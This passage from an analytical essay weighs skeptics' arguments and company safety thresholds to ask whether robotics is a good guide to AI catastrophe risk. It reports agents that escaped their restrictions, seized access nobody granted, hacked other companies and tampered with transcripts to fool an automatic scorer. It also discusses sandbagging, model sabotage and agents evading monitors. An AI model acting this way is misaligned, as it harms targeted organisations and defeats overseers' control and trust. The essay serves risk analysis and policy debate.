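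If companies that are bad at security keep building better hackers, we should expect more break-ins. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases where their agents hacked other companies, four at Anthropic and one at Meta. Containing this many agents takes extraordinary reliability. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents and each has one chance in 10,000 of getting out. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is

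$$1 - 0.9999^{20{,}000} \approx 0.86.$$

Even perfect sandboxes would only prevent accidents at companies that use them. A criminal who wants an AI to attack somebody will not put it in a sandbox, and OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

LeCun told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone is destructive because it terrifies the public. According to De Agostini, LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, where dominant companies shape the rules so that smaller competitors can't keep up. Big companies may well benefit from frightening people, but that doesn't make the warnings false.

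### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer: slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, who doubts Moravec's paradox, has a broader argument for calm that doesn't depend on robots. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers can invent a method in months, but companies then have to turn it into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to change their layouts and how they organised workers. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. An impressive test result may therefore have little effect on the world for years, which leaves time to react.

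Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. People can make an AI more capable while limiting its power. They expect that an AI would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones. If it badly misunderstood its instructions, they think, it would fail in the minor roles first.

LeCun makes a similar point about jobs. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he doesn't expect mass unemployment, partly because new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver the promised productivity gains. This argument is strongest for jobs, because a company that wants to replace its accountants with AI has to satisfy its auditors, insurers and customers, and probably has to change how every other department works.

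Attackers don't need anyone's approval to adopt AI. A criminal gang can use a new model on the day it comes out and try again if the model makes a mistake. Only a few gangs need to adopt it for a serious attack to happen. If there were 1,000 such gangs and only 2% of them used AI for hacking in its first year, an economist would call adoption negligible, but 20 gangs would have the tool. The date of the first serious attack depends on the fastest adopters, while productivity statistics depend on how quickly typical businesses change.

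An AI can do harm before it has any users outside the company that built it. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind the Hugging Face attack. The idea that people will grant AI power only gradually also overlooks that AI can take power without permission. The agents in that attack started with very little access and got more by breaking in.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies can't rely on training models to refuse harmful requests from attackers, because a model often lacks the context to distinguish these requests from harmless ones. An email that urges someone to click a link might be marketing or a scam. They would rather put defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and well-maintained software, and they expect defenders to use AI too.

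This is sensible advice, but it makes slow adoption a problem for the defenders. Hospitals and water companies would have to install the new defences, and the essay expects cautious organisations like these to adopt AI slowly. If an attacker needs a week to start using a new model and a water company needs three years to install a defence against it, slow adoption leaves the company exposed for almost three years rather than giving it extra time.

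The argument is much stronger where AI depends on people to give it control. If humanity lost control by gradually letting AI run companies, armies and government departments, the loss could happen only as fast as those institutions adopted it. Slow adoption also supports Timothy B. Lee's view that it will take a long time to fill the world with robots. But the measure to watch would then be how much authority people give to AI, which could change quickly while robots were still clumsy.

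### Marcus's answer: danger without AGI

Gary Marcus shares much of LeCun's skepticism about language models but has drawn very different conclusions about danger. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, published in March 2023, he agreed with LeCun that these models are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, and he did not expect computers to start rapidly improving themselves any time soon. But he wrote that "you don't have to be superintelligent to create serious problems".

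Marcus worried about what he called mediocre AI, meaning AI that is unreliable but widely used and has access to the outside world. He thought power matters more than intelligence, and that power often comes down to access. In principle, one idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. He noted that a language model had already tricked a person into solving a captcha for it, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out, and that companies were starting to connect models to many kinds of software. He was especially worried about criminals and terrorists, and thought AI-assisted terrorism might lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than COVID-19.

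If Marcus is right, the argument from robotics fails even if today's AI is as limited as LeCun thinks. Marcus's argument is less useful for estimating the damage. Giving an unreliable chatbot access to people's email is very different from giving it access to nuclear weapons, and each of his worst cases requires a long chain of further events. He admits that he has no idea how likely these cases are, and says the 1% he once mentioned was only a thought experiment.

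Marcus sounded much calmer in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, his May 2026 response to the alarm over METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. He objected that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time and covers software tasks rather than intelligence in general. He suspected that much of the recent progress came from connecting models to conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code. He also warned against assuming that a past trend will continue, since a baby that doubles its weight in four months doesn't keep growing at that rate. He guessed that Mythos Preview could do fewer than 20% of the online jobs in the Remote Labor Index benchmark, and that AI had not meaningfully improved at physical jobs. He concluded that there was "no need (yet?) to panic".

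These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon replace most workers, but weaker reasons to feel safe, because unreliability is itself part of the danger, as Marcus argued in his 2023 essay. He didn't repeat that point in May, so a reader could easily have taken his May essay as reassurance about catastrophes as well as jobs.

A low success rate also matters less when many agents work together. Suppose each agent has only a 1% chance of finding the next step in an attack, but any agent that finds it tells the rest. With 700 agents, the chance that somebody finds it is

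$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.999.$$

This overstates the benefit, because agents running on the same few models will tend to make the same mistakes. But it shows how a group can be much more reliable than any of its members, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did share what they found.

By the autumn Marcus was no longer calm. On 26 September, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026), he relayed an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents from OpenAI and other companies, though most had caused no known harm. On 10 October, after news of a fairly serious incident at Anthropic, he called in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) for all such agents to be recalled, comparing them to cars with defective brakes.

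In five months he had gone from seeing no need to panic to demanding a recall. His view of the technology had barely changed. He still thought the agents couldn't be trusted, and he hadn't come to believe that AGI was close. But the agents now had the access to the outside world that he had worried about in 2023, and they were misusing it.

Other skeptics still tie danger to general intelligence. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, asks how close AI companies are to general intelligence and answers that they are not very close to an AI with capabilities that could threaten us. It treats how close we are to general intelligence and how close we are to dangerous AI as the same question, which is easier to defend for extinction, the paper's subject, than for catastrophes in general. Anyone using its answer as a guide to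 all dangerous AI would first need to explain why Marcus is wrong.

### Could digital harm stop short of extinction?

A skeptic could accept that AI will soon be able to do terrible things through computers and still argue that only extinction would require robots. AI Impacts and Michael Vermeer's team at RAND come close to this view when they argue that an AI would first have to be able to do without human workers.

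Marcus has not predicted extinction either, but for a different reason. In June 2023 he said he wasn't very concerned about it for now because "the scenarios are not that concrete" (Taipei Times, 2023). He thought building AI without good control over it posed many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) adds that in March he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but that he did not sign the statement about extinction that AI executives and researchers published in May. A concrete enough scenario would give him reason to change his mind, whether or not robots had improved.

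This answer has better support than LeCun's, but anyone who gives it has to stop using progress in robotics to predict when AI could cause mass casualties or a loss of control.

People disagree about how close the Hugging Face attack came to a loss of control. The Nation quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, as saying that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an expert's impression, not a measurement. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* asks how far such incidents support the claim that AI may become difficult to control.

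The agents' motives count against Cotra's estimate, because they were trying to pass a test. At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, but whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. So the incident is much better evidence that AI can escape its restrictions and work in large groups than that it wants to take over. But AI with a different goal, or terrorists with a similar model, could use the same abilities for something worse.

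### Who has changed their mind?

LeCun's conclusion has stayed the same, but the reason he emphasizes most has changed. In 2024 he dismissed the danger because AI was less intelligent than a cat. When agents did something dangerous in 2026, he blamed the people who were supposed to contain them. He has not yet explained why an AI that needs such careful containment today couldn't cause a catastrophe before it has a good model of the physical world.

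Marcus has become much more worried, for reasons he first gave in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay addresses part of the objection by explaining how to defend against people who misuse AI. But they wrote it more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, and their argument that AI will gain power slowly has to account for agents that take access nobody gave them.

In 2017, Rodney Brooks argued that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the problems it was causing. The Hugging Face attack is a problem for that argument, even if all his forecasts about robot hands come true. The agents at OpenAI were much less capable than the program he had in mind, but their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unauthorised and went ahead.

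Nothing that happened at Hugging Face contradicts Melanie Mitchell's claim that humanlike AI is harder to build than experts expect, so she has less to answer than other skeptics do.

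## What should be watched instead of, or alongside, robots?

A route to catastrophe opens when its last missing ingredient arrives, so the most useful indicator tracks the ingredient likely to arrive last. For a biological weapon, that is probably practical laboratory skill, while for an AI to outlast humanity, it is the work of keeping power stations and chip factories running, so no single measure could track both.

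| Catastrophe | Skills the AI needs | Physical steps left to people | Best current indicator | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass casualties from a pathogen | Design, instructions, troubleshooting | Getting materials, laboratory work, release | Trials of how much AI helps people in a laboratory | Slow and rare; the 2025 trial used models that are now old |
| Mass casualties from long power or water failures | Breaking into many systems and keeping them down | Almost none for the attacker | Complete simulated attacks, especially on industrial equipment | No defenders in the published tests; a break-in is not a lasting outage |
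| Mass casualties or loss of control with the help of recruits | Persuading and organising people | Whatever the plan requires | Experiments on whether AI can get people to act | Only harmless requests so far |
| Loss of control to an AI that evades oversight | Long-term planning, deception, copying itself | Running data centres and power stations | Incidents where agents exceed their instructions, and how long people take to notice | Companies largely decide what to disclose |
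| Loss of control because AI improves too fast to follow | AI research | Making chips, supplying power | Success on long research tasks; the pace of AI progress | Mostly companies' own figures; judgement is hard to test |
| Extinction | Running an industrial economy without people | None, once everyone is dead | The number of people AI still needs, with robot production and repair costs | Nobody has counted those people |

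The table omits METR's time horizons because software skill contributes to several of these routes but probably isn't the last capability required for any of them.

The indicators also differ in how quickly they can be updated for new models. Testers can run a new model through a simulated cyberattack as soon as they have access to it. A laboratory trial takes months, so the models it tested are old by the time the results are out. Quick digital tests could show when a new trial is urgent. For example, if newer models reliably produce the DNA sequences that models often got wrong in the 2025 trial, that trial's reassuring result may no longer hold.

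The time people take to notice an incident is a better measure of loss of control than the number of incidents, which rises when companies run more agents and when they get better at detecting incidents. At Hugging Face, people took eight days to notice. If that time shrinks as agents become more capable, people are keeping up with them, at least when the agents aren't good at hiding.

### Thresholds for particular skills

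AI companies already base their safety rules on specific skills. Anthropic describes its approach as if-then commitments, which require certain safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. It wrote the first version in September 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, to deal with dangers that didn't exist yet. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to predict when a model will reach the threshold, so people who disagree about dates can still agree on the rule.

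OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets two thresholds for each. A model rated "High" significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could create a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

- **Biology and chemistry.** A model is High if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish using connected equipment, without human intervention.
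- **Cybersecurity.** A model is High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. It is Critical if it can do this without human help for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.
- **AI self-improvement.** A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and keeps this up for several months.

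None of these thresholds mentions AGI, and they are meant to cover harms much smaller than the end of civilization. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also has separate thresholds for known and new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can replace the experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred in the world. Better robot hands would do little to relieve that shortage of expertise.

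Another of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could sabotage the organisation using it in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Whether a model crosses this threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on the model and what it can access. The same model might cross it at an AI company, where it could tamper with the training of its successors, but not at a travel agency.

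Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to AGI. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. A model could replace every researcher without having a body, though it would arguably need broad intelligence.

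This part of Anthropic's policy lists robotics, along with energy, weapons and AI itself, as a field where automated research could threaten international security. For now Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because it suits AI's current strengths and partly because faster AI research could lead to all the other threats. On this view, dangerous AI might cause a surge in robotics, so waiting for that surge would mean missing the earlier warning from AI research.

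OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology also mentions machines that act in the physical world, but laboratory equipment would be enough, and a model could also cross it by helping an expert who works by hand. Anthropic also has a rule about physical action, but it applies to customers. Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* reports that a usage policy effective from November 2026 adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions autonomously.

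Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for separate areas, and its September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also has a second document for legal requirements in California and the European Union, which it says covers harmful manipulation, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' policies share features, such as conditions for halting development, but that each developer manages risk in its own way. A "critical" rating may therefore mean different things at different companies.

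### How far to trust the thresholds

The companies that set these thresholds also build the models, run most of the tests and earn money from the results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, which is a problem when they rely on the company's tests.

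Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. For now, the company aims to have outside experts review its risk reports. In a section of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, Claude also reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. This review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent.

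Companies have commercial reasons to look both powerful and careful, especially when they are raising money. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy shortly before its stock-market listing. Investors could read the announcement as a warning or as an advertisement.

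Tests also stop being useful once models get everything right, because a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

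AI's ability to do AI research is often hard to judge because no clear test exists. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold as then defined, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its current policy, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

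A model might also do worse on a test than in real use. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model does worse because it is being tested. OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming the highest plausible score. Anthropic's risk report lists the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

OpenAI makes a danger a tracked category only if it can measure it. Two of the skills that matter most for loss of control are an AI's ability to act alone over long periods and its ability to survive by copying itself to new computers. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both were still research topics without thresholds of their own, so a lack of warnings in these areas may be due to the lack of a system for giving them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework,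 Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023.

OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

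$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Perplexity may be a reasonable measure of general progress, but two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they would help a terrorist.

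Even a perfect test of capability would not give the probability of harm, which also depends on safeguards. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. The company delayed parts of the work, added safeguards, and released Astra in September with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

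The chance of harm from such a model depends on who can use it, whether they want to attack anyone, and how well the safeguards and defenses work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often, before counting the other safeguards. It could therefore be less dangerous than its predecessor in ordinary public use, despite being a much better hacker. It would be far more dangerous if criminals stole it and removed the safeguards, but its rating would still be Critical.

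### An example with invented numbers

Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe with a test, so it helps to see how much depends on it, using an example with invented numbers. Suppose that from year 2, catastrophes that don't need robots have a 1% chance of happening each year. Capable robots arrive in year 12 and make other catastrophes possible, which add a 3% chance each year.

Ten years of risk pass before the robots arrive, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is

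$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

By the end of year 15, the routes without robots have been open for 14 years and the routes with robots for four. The total chance is

$$1 - 0.99^{14} \times 0.97^{4} \approx 23\%.$$

Now suppose the yearly chance without robots is 0.1% instead of 1%. The total falls to about 13%, and only 1 percentage point of it comes before the robots. Progress in robotics would then be a reasonable rough guide to when AI could become catastrophic. With the 1% figure, someone who waited for the robots would face a nearly one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before they arrived.

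These two people could agree about everything to do with robots and still disagree about how large the risk is without them, which better forecasts of robotics can't resolve. Suppose they both learn that capable robots won't arrive until after year 15. One person's estimate of the total risk falls from 23% to 13%, and the other's falls from 13% to 1.4%. Both estimates fall by 10 or 11 percentage points, but the first is still more than half its original size.

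The example treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would give the routes with robots more weight.

### The costs of acting too late or too early

In the same invented example, suppose precautions could halve the yearly risk of catastrophe before robots arrive. People who took them from year 2 would face a 4.9% chance of catastrophe before the robots arrived, and waiting for the robots before taking precautions would add 4.7 percentage points. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, waiting would add only half a point. Precautions that are clearly worth taking at the higher risk could therefore not be worth taking at the lower one.

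Some of the drawbacks are already visible. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in the summer. It has since said that a later, broader pause hurt it competitively, and that it made that decision without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards.

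Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next models by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, and moved dozens of employees to security and safety work. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The company's shares were up 8% at the time, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to ruin the company.

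Precautions can also reduce safety. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may block legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a false alarm keeps a hospital's engineers from using the model to find flaws, attackers with another model may find them first. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument suits any company that doesn't want to stop. It is still a real objection to one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one to rules that apply to everyone.

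A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed warning, because a company can resume training while nobody can undo a pandemic. But a long, widespread halt could also do irreversible harm, since people could die waiting for medicines it delayed. And people would learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

Responses that are harder to reverse should require stronger evidence. A perfect score on a hacking test seems a good enough reason to restrict a model's hacking abilities for a few weeks while testers look more closely. Halting AI development for years would take much stronger evidence, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with AI succeeded many times as often as those without it, or a case of agents hiding a large operation from competent monitors.

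### What robots can still tell us

Robots are still worth watching because they affect the risk of extinction, the risk of conquest by force, and how long an AI in power would have to bargain with human workers. In their debate about self-sufficient AI, Cotra and Lee agreed on much of what to watch over the next two or three years.

**Humanoid production.** Timothy B. Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that specialised machines were still leaving essential jobs to people. Ajeya Cotra puts less weight on humanoids and would count any machine that takes over part of the work. Her view fits the purpose better, since machines don't need a human shape to run a power station, but Lee may be right that the last few jobs in each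 workplace will require something close to a human body.

Cotra would like a graph of how the quality of robot hands improves over time. She also asks whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as factories make more of something. If nobody could build one at any price, the obstacle is a missing invention, and when that will come is much harder to predict. A demonstration of one superb hand would therefore be important news, even if the hand were too expensive to put robots to work.

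Figures for how many hours robots work between breakdowns would be more useful than the prices and demonstration videos that companies publish. Forethought put the price of a commercial humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000 in 2025, but the yearly cost depends on how long the robot lasts. A $100,000 robot that works for five years costs $20,000 a year before repairs and electricity. If it wears out in six months, it costs $200,000 a year, more than most of the workers it might replace.

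**Automation of chip and power supply.** Cotra's proposed map of the system that sustains AI could start with the chipmaker TSMC and electricity production. The share of that work that machines do is the most direct robotics indicator, but job counts alone could be a misleading measure of it. A chip factory that halved its staff might have automated the routine work and kept every engineer who can fix the machines. It would be more informative to measure how long the factory could run with nobody inside, and which faults would stop it.
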